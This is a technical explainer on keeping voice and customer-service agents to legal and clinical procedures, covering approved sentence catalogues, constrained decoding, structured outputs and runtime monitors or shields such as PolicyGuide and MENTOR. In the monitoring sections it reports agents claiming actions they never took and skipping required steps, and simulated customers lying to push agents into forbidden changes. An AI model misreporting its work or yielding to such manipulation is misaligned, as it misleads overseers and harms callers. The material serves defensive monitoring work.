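The debt-collection agent built by Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues says only sentences from a catalogue, and the order in which it says them has legal consequences. Under Thai law, a collector who reaches someone other than the debtor may ask only where to contact the debtor. When speaking to the debtor, the collector must give their own name, the creditor's name and the amount owed. Every creditor adds its own steps, and the team wanted one model that could follow a new creditor's procedure without further training. The model also had to run on the client's own hardware, a single accelerator with 40 GB of memory, as part of a voice system that has about one second in total for each spoken turn.

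Each deployment has a single file, called a FlowSpec. In a representative case, it contains 15 states, 7 tools, 35 constraints and a catalogue of 57 sentences. Programs use the same file in four ways:

- **Instruction.** One program turns the states, the rules and the catalogue into the text that the model reads.
- **Tool gates.** The surrounding software reads from the file when the agent may use each tool. For example, the agent can check the account only after the person confirms their name, must do so before the step that discloses the balance, and can do so once per call.
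- **Training data.** Another program walks through the states and writes down what the agent should do after each thing the customer might say.
- **Tests.** A checker uses the same states to decide which tools, sentences and final outcome a test call should contain.

The model also speaks through a tool, calling "reply" with the numbers of one or more catalogue entries. The software looks up the sentences, fills in details such as the amount from its own records and sends the result to the speech engine, so the model writes none of the wording. If the customer asks a common question, the agent can answer it from the catalogue and return to the step it left.

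The team trained the model on many procedures so that it would learn to read the file it was given. They started with eight base procedures, four for debt collection and four for other calls, such as appointment reminders and surveys. A program varied the tool names, identity checks, limits on payment requests and other features to produce 340 procedures. The team chose one of the eight base procedures and set aside every procedure derived from it, which left 297 for training. For each of the 2,506 training conversations these produced, the program shuffled and renumbered the catalogue so the model couldn't learn that entry 12 was always the greeting. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, took about five hours on one GPU.

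The test used 43 scripted calls under four procedures that the model had not seen. One procedure came from the withheld family, and the other three were related to procedures in the training data. A call passed only if it passed every check. Some checks depended on the procedure, such as whether the agent used the required tools and recorded the right outcome. Others depended on the conversation, such as whether the agent entered the date the customer gave.

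| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Calls passed, all procedures | 15 of 43 | 40 of 43 |
| Calls passed, related families | 7 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Calls passed, withheld family | 8 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Procedure checks, related families | 71% | 100% |
| Procedure checks, withheld family | 67% | 93% |
| Conversation checks | 97% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| Required spoken items delivered | 146 of 157 | 157 of 157 |

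Every call that passed before training also passed afterwards. The untrained model already matched its actions to what the customer said, and most of its failures came from skipping tools or recording the wrong outcome. After training, the only failed checks were three missing tool calls and three outcome errors, all in the withheld family.

The last row comes closest to measuring coverage. The untrained model left out 11 required items, about 7%, and the trained model left out none. Items within a call are not independent, but even if all 157 were, zero omissions would be compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true omission rate of nearly 2%. At that rate, about one in ten calls with five required items would be incomplete.

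An untrained model with 27 billion parameters passed 37 of the 43 calls. The trained small model passed three more, but that difference is too small to mean much, especially since one model passed 8 of 21 calls in one run and 9 of the same 21 in another. The larger model's parameters take up about 54 GB at 16-bit precision, too much for the client's accelerator. They would take up about 27 GB at 8 bits, but the team didn't test compressed models. An operator with better hardware might therefore get most of the benefit from the FlowSpec and the catalogue without training.

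### What the catalogue guarantees

The debt-collection agent can speak only approved sentences, so a lawyer can read all 57 before the first call. This guarantee holds only if the software rejects any number that isn't in the catalogue or restricts the model's tokens so that it can't write such a number.

The model must still choose the right sentence in time. The catalogue in the "reply" tool covers the whole conversation rather than the current step, and the untrained model chose four sentences that didn't belong anywhere on the call's path. Baidu's design is stricter and gives its model only the replies that the current state allows. A narrower list prevents many early disclosures, but it may omit the sentence the caller needs if the program is in the wrong state.

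An approved sentence can also be false. "Your appointment is confirmed" is false if the booking failed, and a slot can insert the wrong person's balance into a lawful disclosure. Code should check the fact behind such a sentence before the agent says it. The gate in the FlowSpec example does some of this by waiting until the person has confirmed their name, but someone else, such as the debtor's brother, could also say yes. A stricter procedure would ask for something only the debtor is likely to know.

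The study used scripted customers and text conversations, so speech recognition errors played no part. The programs generated the customers' behavior from the same procedures that the agent had to follow, which probably made these customers easier to understand than real callers. Only one family of procedures was entirely new to the model. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues didn't test the effect of removing each part of their method in turn (an ablation), so they can't say whether the gain came from the variety of procedures, the shuffled catalogues or simply more training. They also didn't compare the model with a hosted model given the same instruction.

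The tests also cover only a small part of the rules. In the representative deployment, a program can check 8 constraints, but another 27 appear in the prompt as ordinary text, and nothing verifies that the model obeys them. The system doesn't cover rules about when and how often to call. An audit also found defects in the shared specification that the tests derived from it couldn't detect.

### Free wording with a check

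A catalogue would be too restrictive for most of a health call, because nobody can write an approved answer to every question about medicines. The model can instead draft an item in its own words, which is then checked. For the emergency referral, code first looks for the exact name and number of the service. A judge then decides whether the draft includes an instruction to act now. If either check fails, the program discards the draft and plays the fixed sentence.

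The check for exact words guarantees only that those words are present. "You don't need to call 911 unless it gets worse" contains the right number, so the judge has to catch the reversed meaning. Suppose the model words 2% of referrals badly and the judge catches 90% of those. In 10,000 referrals, 200 drafts are bad and 20 of them reach callers. If the judge also rejects 5% of the good drafts, 490 callers hear the fixed sentence unnecessarily. They lose very little, since that sentence is an approved one, so the operator can make the judge strict.

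Without a check, free wording seems to become less reliable as conversations grow longer. In Anthropic's tests on conversations about suicide and self-harm, run without a system prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in 86% of longer scenarios. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the longer scenarios varied in urgency and the test judged more than the referral. Newer models may do better.

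Checking also adds a delay, because the agent can't speak until the judge has processed the whole reply. Many voice agents otherwise begin speaking before the model has finished. Zhang and colleagues at Baidu aim to respond within 200 milliseconds so that people don't hang up, which is too little time to run a second large model. On the health line, it makes sense to play the fixed referral immediately and use checked free wording afterwards, when a caller says she didn't understand or asks what to tell the ambulance service.

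### Wording for the health line

The five obligations need different amounts of control:

| Obligation | Delivery | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | The telephone system plays a recording, and code adds it to the history | It is the same for every caller |
| Identity check | The model asks in its own words | The lookup tool decides whether the answer is right |
| Red-flag questions | Code inserts the next unanswered question, and the model rephrases it only if the caller is confused | The wording can change the answer |
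| Emergency referral | Code inserts a fixed sentence and ends the turn | The number and the urgency both have to be right |
| When to seek further help | The model chooses from a catalogue arranged by symptom | The advice depends on the problem, but clinicians can approve it in advance |

The wording of the red-flag questions can change the answer, even though they may look like ordinary conversation. A caller who feels pressure in his chest could truthfully answer no to "Any chest pain?" and yes to "Any pain, tightness or pressure in your chest?" Clinicians should therefore choose the words, and any rephrasing should keep all three symptoms.

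The main danger with the closing advice is choosing the wrong entry. A caller who rang about a cough and later mentioned a rash might hear only the cough advice. Code can reduce the harm by adding one general sentence to every entry, telling the caller to ring back if anything gets worse or a new symptom appears.

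## Forcing required text during generation

When a caller doesn't understand a red-flag question, the agent has to rephrase it but still mention pain, tightness and pressure. Constrained decoding applies such a requirement while the model is writing, whereas a judge can only check the finished draft. At each token, a program blocks or reweights the model's choices so that the finished message satisfies a formal rule.

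### Masks and automata

Suppose a model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.5 as the next word, "doctor" 0.3 and "pharmacist" 0.2, and a rule forbids "doctor". The program sets the probability of "doctor" to zero, which is called masking. The other two add up to 0.7, so the program divides each by 0.7 (renormalization), giving "nurse" 0.71 and "pharmacist" 0.29. It then draws a word as usual and repeats the process for the next one.

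A rule about a phrase also requires a record of how much of the phrase the model has written. Programs usually keep this record in a finite automaton, a small state machine that reads the text one token at a time. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, draw one for the phrase "gets cold". The automaton for "automated assistant" has the same shape:

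| Current state | After "automated" | After "assistant" | After any other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Half | Start | Start |
| Half | Half | Done | Start |
| Done | Done | Done | Done |

To forbid the phrase, the program blocks the word "assistant" in the Half state and nothing else. To require the phrase, it blocks the end-of-message token in both Start and Half. The model then can't finish its message without the phrase, but blocking the token doesn't make the phrase appear soon or in a sensible place.

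Real tokens complicate the table because a model may write "assistant" as one token or two, and a capital letter changes the token. The automaton needs a path for every spelling that should count. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) describes this mismatch between a model's tokens and a rule's units as the main source of complexity in such decoders.

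### A worked greeting

Consider a very simple model that can open a greeting in only two ways. The greeting must contain "automated assistant".

| Opening | Probability | What the model does next |
|---|---|---|
| "Hello, this is Anna from the clinic." | 0.90 | Ends (0.95); adds "How can I help?" and ends (0.04); adds "I'm an automated assistant." and ends (0.01) |
| "Hello, you've reached the clinic's" | 0.10 | Adds "automated assistant." and ends (0.60); adds "front desk." and ends (0.40) |

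Without a constraint, the phrase appears in 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 6.9% of greetings.

Suppose the program blocks only the end token. Both openings can still lead to the phrase, so their probabilities don't change, and 90% of greetings begin with Anna. After that opening, the program removes the 0.95 probability of ending and divides the other two probabilities by 0.05. "How can I help?" rises to 0.80 and "I'm an automated assistant" to 0.20. This means 72% of all greetings continue with "How can I help?" and then get stuck, because the model's only next step was to end. Another 4% get stuck after "front desk." A real model would keep generating text, because it gives every token at least a tiny probability and the mask scales up the probabilities that remain. It would ramble until the phrase appeared or the message reached its length limit. If the program forces the phrase in just before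 the limit, the caller may hear "How can I help? automated assistant".

The alternative is to multiply the probability of each option by the chance that the phrase will still appear if the model takes it:

p(next | text so far, phrase required) ∝ p(next | text so far) × p(phrase appears | text so far, next)

The Anna opening gets a weight of 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the other opening gets 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06. These renormalize to 13% and 87%. From then on, every option that can't lead to the phrase has zero weight.

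| Result | End token blocked | Each step weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting begins with Anna | 90% | 13% |
| Phrase appears in a natural place | 24% | 100% |
| Greeting gets stuck without the phrase | 76% | 0% |

The weighted method produces the same mix of greetings as drawing complete, unconstrained greetings and discarding those without the phrase. Discarding would take an average of 14 or 15 drafts per greeting here. The weighted method needs only one draft, but it requires calculating the chance that the phrase will appear. In a real model, this calculation adds up the probabilities of all possible continuations that contain the phrase, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the message.

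### Searching among several drafts

Early methods avoided this calculation by comparing drafts. Beam search keeps several partial drafts, extends each by a token and retains the most probable ones. If a translation must use a rare term, ordinary beam search tends to drop the drafts that contain it. *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search* (Hokamp and Liu, 2017) therefore groups drafts by how many required tokens they contain. It compares drafts only within each group and takes the final sentence from the group whose drafts contain every required token.

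The number of groups grows linearly with the number of required tokens. A related method keeps a separate group for each combination of required words, so ten words require 1,024 groups. *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation* (Post and Vilar, 2018) divides a single beam of fixed size among the groups, so extra requirements no longer add drafts.

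Grid beam search tends to put common words first. A draft that already contains a rare word is less probable than one with the same number of common words, so the search often drops it early. In *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, Papay and Klinger (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 400 tasks that each required a set of related words, and found a correlation of −0.28 between a word's frequency and its position. Adding an estimate of how hard the remaining words would be to include shrank the correlation to −0.06 and made the resulting sentences more probable under the model.

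A voice agent has a further problem with beam search. It can't start speaking until the search ends, because another draft may still win.

### Guidance from a simpler model

Ctrl-G, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, keeps the weighting formula but estimates the difficult probability with a hidden Markov model. This simpler kind of model moves at random among a fixed set of hidden states, each of which has its own token probabilities. On its own it would write poor text. But what it does next depends only on its current hidden state, so a program can calculate exactly how likely it is to produce the phrase in the tokens that remain:

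1. At the last position, the program assigns a value of 1 if the automaton is in Done and 0 otherwise.
2. One position earlier, it averages those values over all possible next tokens and hidden states, separately for each combination of hidden state and automaton state.
3. It works back to the first position in this way and stores the results.
4. While the language model writes, the program uses the stored values to estimate the chance of completing the phrase after each candidate token. It multiplies the language model's probability by that estimate.

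The operator trains the hidden Markov model once, on text sampled from the language model, and can change the required phrase without retraining. If the hidden Markov model's estimates are poor, the phrase may appear in an awkward place, but the message will still contain it, because any ending without the phrase gets a weight of zero.

Zhang and colleagues compared Ctrl-G with a masking library on a sentence that had to end with "in the park". The library's output ended "an heavily secured.in the park", while Ctrl-G generated "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

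Ctrl-G was also tested on story passages, using a language model with 7 billion parameters. The output had to contain given phrases, stay within a length range, or both. Ctrl-G met the constraints every time. GPT-4, which was given them only as instructions, met them in 57% of continuations and 36% of insertions into existing text. Human raters, who didn't know about the constraints, scored Ctrl-G's continuations at 4.13 out of 5 with no constraint and 3.98 with required phrases. With only 100 passages per condition, that small drop could be noise. GPT-4's continuations scored higher, at about 4.4 to 4.5 in the same two conditions, but often left out the phrases. Newer models follow such instructions much better. Both systems picked the best of 128 samples for each passage, which a telephone agent has no time to do.

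Later work has dealt with the length limit and the size of the automaton. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, point out that ordinary masking allows a token if any valid ending exists, however long. Their mask also counts the tokens left and blocks any token that would leave too few for a valid ending. In a test on 1,000 function calls with a limit of 128 tokens, ordinary masking produced valid output 95% to 99% of the time, and the counting mask did so every time. Compared with unconstrained generation, the counting mask was 10% slower and ordinary masking was 8% slower.

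Counting alone would allow the phrase in the toy greeting to come as late as the last two words, so Dang and colleagues also tested a version guided by a hidden Markov model, which made generation 3 to 10 times slower. Its effect on quality was mixed. On database queries, the guided version scored 56.2% with a single draft, compared with 59.8% for ordinary masking. With four drafts, which the program reweighted and resampled as they grew, the guided version scored 67.9%, compared with 65.4% for ordinary masking.

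An automaton for phrases that may come in any order has to record which ones have appeared, so each extra phrase can double its size. In *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, Sun and Meel (2026) extend the guidance to a more compact kind of automaton and prove a limit on the error in its estimates. The health line wouldn't need this, since its five phrases give only 32 combinations.

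### Correcting the distortion

In the toy greeting, masking kept the Anna opening at 90%, although only 13% of the greetings that naturally contain the phrase begin that way. This distortion affects every kind of masked output. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states the general result that sampling with a mask differs from conditioning the model on the rule unless each token is also weighted by its chance of leading to output that satisfies the rule.

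*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how masking can distort a model's probabilities, using strings of five binary digits. A string may start with 1 and continue freely, but if it starts with 0, the remaining digits must all be 0. That leaves 17 valid strings, so a model that treats all strings equally should produce 00000 one time in 17. With masking, it produces 00000 half the time, because it still chooses 0 as the first digit half the time and the rule then forces the rest to be 0.

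Some methods correct the distortion by sampling repeatedly and adjusting the weights. One, ASAp, ran up to 20 times slower than masking in tests by Özgü and colleagues. Their method, SHIM, trains a small model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs to predict whether a partial output will end up valid. The model's inputs are the candidate token and the state that the masking software already keeps. SHIM brought the output four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking did, as measured by KL divergence, and took at most 1.25 times as long. The tests used formulas and database queries, whose grammars have many informative states. The automaton for "automated assistant" has only three states, and both openings of the toy greeting leave it in Start, so this kind of correction would have much less information to use.

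For a conversation, the easiest remedy is to also ask for the phrase in the prompt. A mask changes a message only when the model would otherwise have drawn a blocked token. If the prompted model includes the phrase in 98% of messages on its own, the mask leaves those messages unchanged, but the other 2% may still read badly. When the mask stops the model from ending a message, the program could discard the draft and play a fixed sentence instead.

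### Mandatory fields in hosted models

An operator that runs its own model can apply masks with libraries such as llguidance, Outlines and XGrammar, all listed in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026). Companies that host models usually control the decoding and accept a JSON schema from the customer. JSON is a text format for records with named fields, and the schema lists the fields and what each may contain. The host turns the schema into a mask, which prevents the model from finishing the record until every mandatory field is present.

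When the health line gives advice, the schema could require these fields:

| Field | What the model may write | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| new_symptom | "yes", "no" or "unclear" | Returns to the red-flag questions unless the value is "no" |
| further_help | The code of one approved sentence | Looks up the sentence and speaks it after the answer |
| answer | Free text | Speaks it |

Even if the model left the closing advice out of its answer, the record would still contain a code, and the program would speak the matching sentence. Putting "further_help" before "answer" also helps preserve the code if a length limit cuts the record short.

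The three largest providers offer this feature with different rules. The table is based on Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, OpenAI's *Structured outputs* and Google's *Structured outputs* as they stood between August and October 2026, and on Google Cloud's *Structured output* and Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
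| Mandatory fields | Yes | All fields must be mandatory | Yes |
| List of permitted values | Yes, but capitals may differ | Yes | Yes (text values only on Google Cloud) |
| Order of fields | Mandatory fields first, then optional ones | As in the schema | As in the schema, since Gemini 2.5 |
| Rule that the interface doesn't support | Returns an error | Returns an error | Google Cloud ignores it |

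The last row matters most for a guarantee because a developer on Google Cloud could add an unsupported rule, get well-formed records back and assume that the rule applies. Before relying on any rule, the developer should send a prompt that asks the model to break it.

Anthropic and OpenAI also support text patterns, although OpenAI doesn't for fine-tuned models. A pattern could require the field for a rephrased red-flag question to contain "pain", "tightness" and "pressure" in that order. The mask blocks the field's closing quotation mark until all three words have appeared, just as it blocked the end token in the greeting. Anthropic's patterns lack lookahead, the usual shorthand for requiring several words in any order, so a pattern would have to list all six possible orders to allow any of them. Anthropic also rejects minimum-length rules, so a mandatory free-text field can be empty unless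 a pattern requires at least one letter.

A mandatory field can still be missing from the output. Both companies warn that a refusal may not follow the schema and that a length limit can cut the record short. OpenAI also warns that a content filter can stop the output partway. On a health line, refusals are probably most likely when a caller talks about self-harm or an overdose, which is when the referral matters most. A model with tools may also call a tool instead of replying, and that response contains no record. The interface reports each of these outcomes, so code can detect them and play the fixed sentence.

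A field can also contain an invented value. OpenAI warns that a model may make up content to fit the schema when the input is unrelated to the schema. This is why "new_symptom" needs the value "unclear". If the only choices were "yes" and "no", the model would have to pick one even when the caller had said nothing about new symptoms.

When a telephone service uses Anthropic's interface, the first request with a new schema takes longer because the software has to compile it. The compiled version expires 24 hours after its last use, so the operator should send a test request for each schema before a caller needs it. The operator also has to keep patients' health information out of the schema, because Anthropic doesn't protect stored schemas the way it protects prompts and responses. For example, a schema must not list a particular caller's medicines as the permitted values.

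### What one masked message leaves open

A mask covers a single message. If every message must include "automated assistant", the agent will repeat the phrase throughout the call. If only the greeting must include it, the state machine has to apply the mask in the right turn. For the emergency referral, the state machine also relies on the detector. As with a fixed sentence, a caller can interrupt or hang up before the required words play.

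The required phrase can also appear in a denial. Suppose that, in the toy greeting, the 0.04 for "How can I help?" belonged to "I'm not an automated assistant" instead. This could happen if the system prompt assigned the model the role of a receptionist called Anna. The denial contains the phrase, so the weighted method would give it 0.90 × 0.04 = 0.036 out of a new total of 0.105. About 34% of greetings would then satisfy the rule while denying being automated. The phrase is just as useless in an irrelevant sentence, such as "Our automated assistant is unavailable today".

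Requiring a longer phrase, such as "you are speaking with an automated assistant", would rule out these two sentences. But once the operator has fixed a whole sentence, it's simpler for code to insert it directly. Constrained decoding is more useful when the model has to write a sentence around required words, such as the three symptoms in a rephrased question. Even then, a judge has to check that the sentence still asks about the symptoms.

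## Monitoring the checklist while the conversation runs

An obligation can stay open for most of a call, or reopen when a caller changes an answer, but a mask covers only one message and a guard only one move. A monitor is a program that tracks open obligations throughout the conversation and can intervene before the agent does something that must wait until they are met. It usually relies on a judge to interpret what the speakers say.

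### The loop

On the health line, a monitor could work like this:

1. When the call starts, code loads the five obligation records into a list and marks each one as waiting for its trigger, open or met.
2. After each turn, code sends the judge the recent conversation and the open items. For each item, the judge returns "met", "not met" or "unclear". If it returns "met", it must also copy the exact words that meet the item and name the speaker.
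3. Code looks for those words in that speaker's part of the transcript. If it can't find them, the item stays open.
4. The judge also reports new triggers, such as a mention of self-harm, and any answer the caller has taken back. Code opens or reopens the items concerned.
5. Before a restricted act, code checks whether every item that the act requires has been met. The health line restricts reading the record, giving advice and hanging up. A shop would add taking a payment.
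6. If an item is missing, code blocks the act, has the agent supply the item (a repair) or passes the call to a person (an escalation).

Suppose a caller with a cough says, "No pain, no. I get puffed on the stairs, but I'm always like that." The judge records a "no" for chest pain and quotes the first three words. It returns "unclear" for trouble breathing. When the agent drafts advice about cough medicine, code withholds the draft because the breathing question is still open, and has the agent ask whether the caller's breathing is worse than usual.

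As with the state machine's guards, the quotation rules out invented answers but not misreadings. The judge can also attach a real quotation to the wrong item. *CompliBench* (2026) gives the example of an insurance call in which the agent transfers the caller to a human and then politely says goodbye. The judge correctly found no violation, but it matched the goodbye to the rule about transfers instead of the rule about ending calls politely. A live monitor that made this mistake would leave the closing item open and probably make the agent say goodbye twice. Asking about each item separately should reduce such mix-ups, but it requires more judge calls.

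PolicyGuide, the external tracker for customer-service policies, is close to this design, and its verifier cites evidence for each step. Kang and colleagues require a tool result as evidence for facts, but accept the user's own words for a choice or consent. On the health line, "I'm already registered" wouldn't complete the identity check, but "yes, I'll call an ambulance" would count as agreement. In tests with simulated customers who lied to obtain forbidden changes, 8.7% of attempts succeeded against PolicyGuide, compared with 20% against the agent alone.

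### What belongs in code

Code should decide everything that can be determined from the log, including which of two events came first and how often the agent has asked a question. The monitor needs the judge only for questions of meaning, such as whether a draft contains advice. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) divides the work similarly. A model sorts each remark into one or more of eight operations, such as raising or resolving a question, and code then updates and checks the record without calling a model again. Checks in code are also fast. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) found that they take negligible time compared with the tens to hundreds of milliseconds needed for a single model or tool call.

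A judge also needs a complete record. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) tested judges on records that were missing some of an agent's tool calls. When Claude Opus 5 saw each record only up to the step in question, as a live monitor would, it flagged 2 of 30 faulty steps. After the researchers restored the calls, it flagged 20. None of the three judges identified which calls were missing. Code can find them by comparing the record with the source log, and should do so before it consults the judge.

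The transcript alone can mislead a monitor too, because agents sometimes say they have done things they haven't. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which covers 3,300 simulated phone calls, found agents reporting completed actions with no tool result to support them. In one bank procedure, the agent had to offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it. Some agents skipped the offer, though the conversation still flowed smoothly, and reading the tool log alongside the transcript revealed the missing step. On the health line, the monitor should never accept the words "I've checked your record" as proof that an item has been met.

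Barke and Murali (2026) point out in *Agents as Software* that the same run can produce several event logs, and that monitors reading different logs may reach different verdicts on whether the agent broke a rule. This can happen even when every log is complete. Suppose the voice system generates advice a second before the caller answers the last red-flag question but plays it afterwards. The advice is out of order in a log of generated text but not in a log of played audio. The health line should use the time when the caller heard the advice.

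### Before or after the caller hears it

The judge can run at three points in a turn, and each has a different effect on the call:

| When the judge runs | What it can prevent | What the caller notices |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent writes its reply | Forgotten items, if the agent follows the reminder | A pause before the reply |
| After the draft, before the caller hears it | Early advice or an early goodbye | A longer pause, because the draft must be complete |
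| While the reply is playing | Nothing already heard, but code can cut the reply short or correct it | Usually no extra pause |

Kang and colleagues prove that even a monitor that never makes a mistake can guarantee that an agent stays within a procedure only if it runs before every action that could be the agent's first departure from it. A monitor that runs only before tool calls therefore misses any departure in what the agent says. PolicyGuide doesn't fully meet the condition either, because it normally runs once per user turn and the agent may take several actions before the next check.

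The extra checks still helped. PolicyGuide's agent reached the right result and followed every required step in 56.2% of 160 runs of telecom tasks, compared with 17.5% for the agent alone and 13.1% for an agent with a guard that checked only account changes. The verifier's model calls cost about $0.40 per conversation.

In a voice call, the main drawback of holding replies for a judge to check is silence. If the judge takes 0.8 seconds and the agent speaks 20 times, holding every reply adds 16 seconds to the call. Holding only the three replies that contain advice adds 2.4 seconds. The simulated callers in *τ-Voice* (2026) ask whether the agent is still there after a long silence, and they hang up if two such questions get no response. The designers wrote this rule for the simulator, so it isn't evidence of how long real callers will wait, but hang-ups after silence are a sensible thing to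 test.

The health line should probably hold back only restricted acts and run its other checks while the agent's speech plays. A small, fast classifier can pick out the drafts that contain advice, and during playback a slower judge can check for advice the classifier missed.

### Choosing between a block, a repair and a person

The right response depends on the item and on whether the caller has already heard or lost something:

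| Missing item | If the monitor notices in time | If it notices too late |
|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | Play the recording before the first question | Play it at once and log the breach |
| Identity check | Refuse to open the record | Stop reading from the record and report a possible privacy breach |
| Red-flag questions | Hold the advice and ask the next question | Ask now, and withdraw the advice unless the answer is a clear "no" |
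| Emergency referral | Replace the draft with the fixed referral | Cut off the agent's speech and play the referral |
| When to seek further help | Refuse to hang up and speak the advice | Send a text or call back |

Making up a missed step late can protect the caller, but it doesn't satisfy the rule. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, doesn't accept telling the caller the result afterwards as a confirmation if the agent had to get the caller's agreement before acting. Likewise, the health line's log should still show that the agent broke the required order, even after it asks the missed question.

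The judge may be wrong, so the number of times it can block the agent needs a limit. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini decide, on each turn, whether a conversation contained enough information for the main model to attempt an answer. This lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 8 to 19 percentage points for all five models they tested. The judge and the models are old and fairly small, but a newer judge can also block an agent that is ready to proceed. After two blocks for the same reason, the health line could pass the call to a nurse, as it does after two unclear answers.

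The operator also has to decide what happens when the judge crashes or takes too long. PolicyGuide lets the agent continue. That may be acceptable for a flight booking, but the health line needs a separate fallback for each act. The record should stay closed until identity is confirmed. Code can deliver the remaining red-flag questions from the approved list before the agent gives advice, and a general sentence about when to seek help before the call ends.

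### AgentLTL

AgentLTL turns written rules into checks on a log of tool calls. A person writes each rule in temporal logic and gives it a weight, and code then calculates a compliance score:

compliance = 1 − (weight of the broken rules ÷ weight of all the rules)

If the health line had five equally weighted rules and the agent broke one, the call would score 0.8 despite failing on coverage. The score is more useful for comparing agents or training them than for certifying a call.

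The same rules can also block calls during a run. Elkoussy and Perez tested two ways of doing this with seven models on 12 kinds of procedure, using simple arithmetic tools. "Block-and-warn" refuses a call that breaks a rule and explains why, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it exactly. "Soft-block" never lets the call through and ends the run after repeated violations of the same rule.

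| Setting | Average compliance across the seven models |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 76% |
| Block-and-warn | 85% |
| Soft-block | 75% |

Block-and-warn helped five of the seven models, especially DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose compliance rose from 60% to 87%. Two models that already scored well got slightly worse. Correct final answers increased by only about two percentage points on average. Soft-block did badly because it ended the run before the agent could recover, which is a good argument for repairing a health call instead of cutting it off. But the health line couldn't use block-and-warn for the identity check, because an agent could open a stranger's record by asking twice.

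The compliance score can also serve as a training reward. Elkoussy and Perez trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 300 examples. Half the reward was for compliance, and the rest was for the answer and for similarity to a reference run. On the full benchmark, the model's compliance rose from 56% to 78% and its correct answers from 13% to 57%, while its average number of tool calls fell from about 50 to 9. Training took about 317 hours on a single small NVIDIA machine. Because a program generated the benchmark's rules, the study doesn't measure the time experts would need to write rules for a real service, which may cost more than the training.

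### MENTOR

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, automate much of that writing. Their system reads a procedural manual, such as a company's rules for booking travel, and builds a shield, which is a program that checks every proposed tool call:

1. One model translates the manual into temporal rules and limits on the arguments of each tool.
2. A second model writes example runs and labels them as compliant or not. Code finds disagreements between the labels and the rules, and the models revise both, with a third model settling disputes.
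3. Code treats the rules as a game between the agent and its environment. At each point, it works out which calls would make compliance impossible and which would bring the task closer to completion.
4. During a run, a labeling model turns the request and any free-text tool results into fixed labels. Code then allows or blocks each call.

In the main example, the manual requires a distance check before any booking. If the agent tries to book a train without one, the shield blocks the call, quotes the rule and supplies the exact call that checks the distance. The shield also keeps a list of unfinished duties and refuses the call that ends the task while any remain. A second version of the shield changes the probabilities of the agent's tokens, as in constrained decoding, so that the agent is less likely to propose a prohibited call.

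The tests used three benchmarks covering eight domains. Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it only if all five runs succeeded. These are some of the results for the version that gives written feedback:

| Domain | Agent | No shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4 mini | 34% | 61% |
| Airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 64% |
| Retail | GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 40% |
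| Retail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 26% |
| Healthcare | Qwen3 8B | 23% | 92% |
| Healthcare | Qwen3.6 27B | 87% | 92% |

These figures count a run as successful only if it completed the task and followed the manual. The margins of error are several points, so the smallest gains could be noise. Single-run success rates improved less. In the airline domain, GPT-5.4 mini's rose from 47% to 65%, while Haiku's stayed at 67%, so the shield mostly made Haiku's results more consistent.

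One of the benchmarks also missed a serious fault. In its patient-intake domain, agents had to look up a patient's details and then register the patient using the results, but the scorer didn't check what they entered. Among the unshielded Qwen3 runs marked as successful, 68% had registered details that didn't match the lookups. None of the successful runs with written feedback from the shield had such a mismatch.

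Telling the agent what to do next seems to account for much of the benefit. DynaGuard, which uses a language model to judge each call, once blocked Gemma 4 fifty times in a row because it misread a rule about confirmations. In a domain of company IT tasks, DynaGuard lowered Gemma 4's single-run success from 63% to 39%, while MENTOR raised it to 84%. DynaGuard also added about two seconds to each tool call, compared with a tenth of a second for MENTOR. Weak agents can still ignore good advice. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B had to check a food inventory before giving a patient milk. The shield blocked the milk and suggested the check, but the model tried other calls and left the patient untreated. It succeeded with the version that altered its token probabilities.

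The labeling model cost between 0.06 and 1.24 US cents per task. The models that wrote the rules ran on a $100-a-month subscription, and they need to do this only once per manual. Using a cheaper model for either job can hurt results. In one domain, Qwen3 8B passed 80% of tasks three times in a row when GPT-4.1 did the labeling, but only 2% to 7% when any of five untrained open-weight models did. In the airline and retail tests, the shield let the agent finish after 25 calls even if a duty was still open.

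MENTOR acts only on tool calls, and Anand and colleagues say it doesn't suit agents that have to talk with people. On the health line, it could protect the record and the hang-up, which go through tool calls, but not the spoken advice. An agent that speaks through a tool, like the debt collector with its numbered catalogue, might be an exception because each sentence it says is also a tool call, but nobody seems to have tested this.

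### Turns that sound right

Both systems need written rules. A monitor can instead learn what correct conversations look like and flag those that don't fit. In *DIALFORK*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this from what they call procedural hallucinations, in which each sentence is plausible but the conversation doesn't follow its procedure. For example, an agent booking an apartment viewing might announce that the booking is complete before asking which apartment the customer wants to see.

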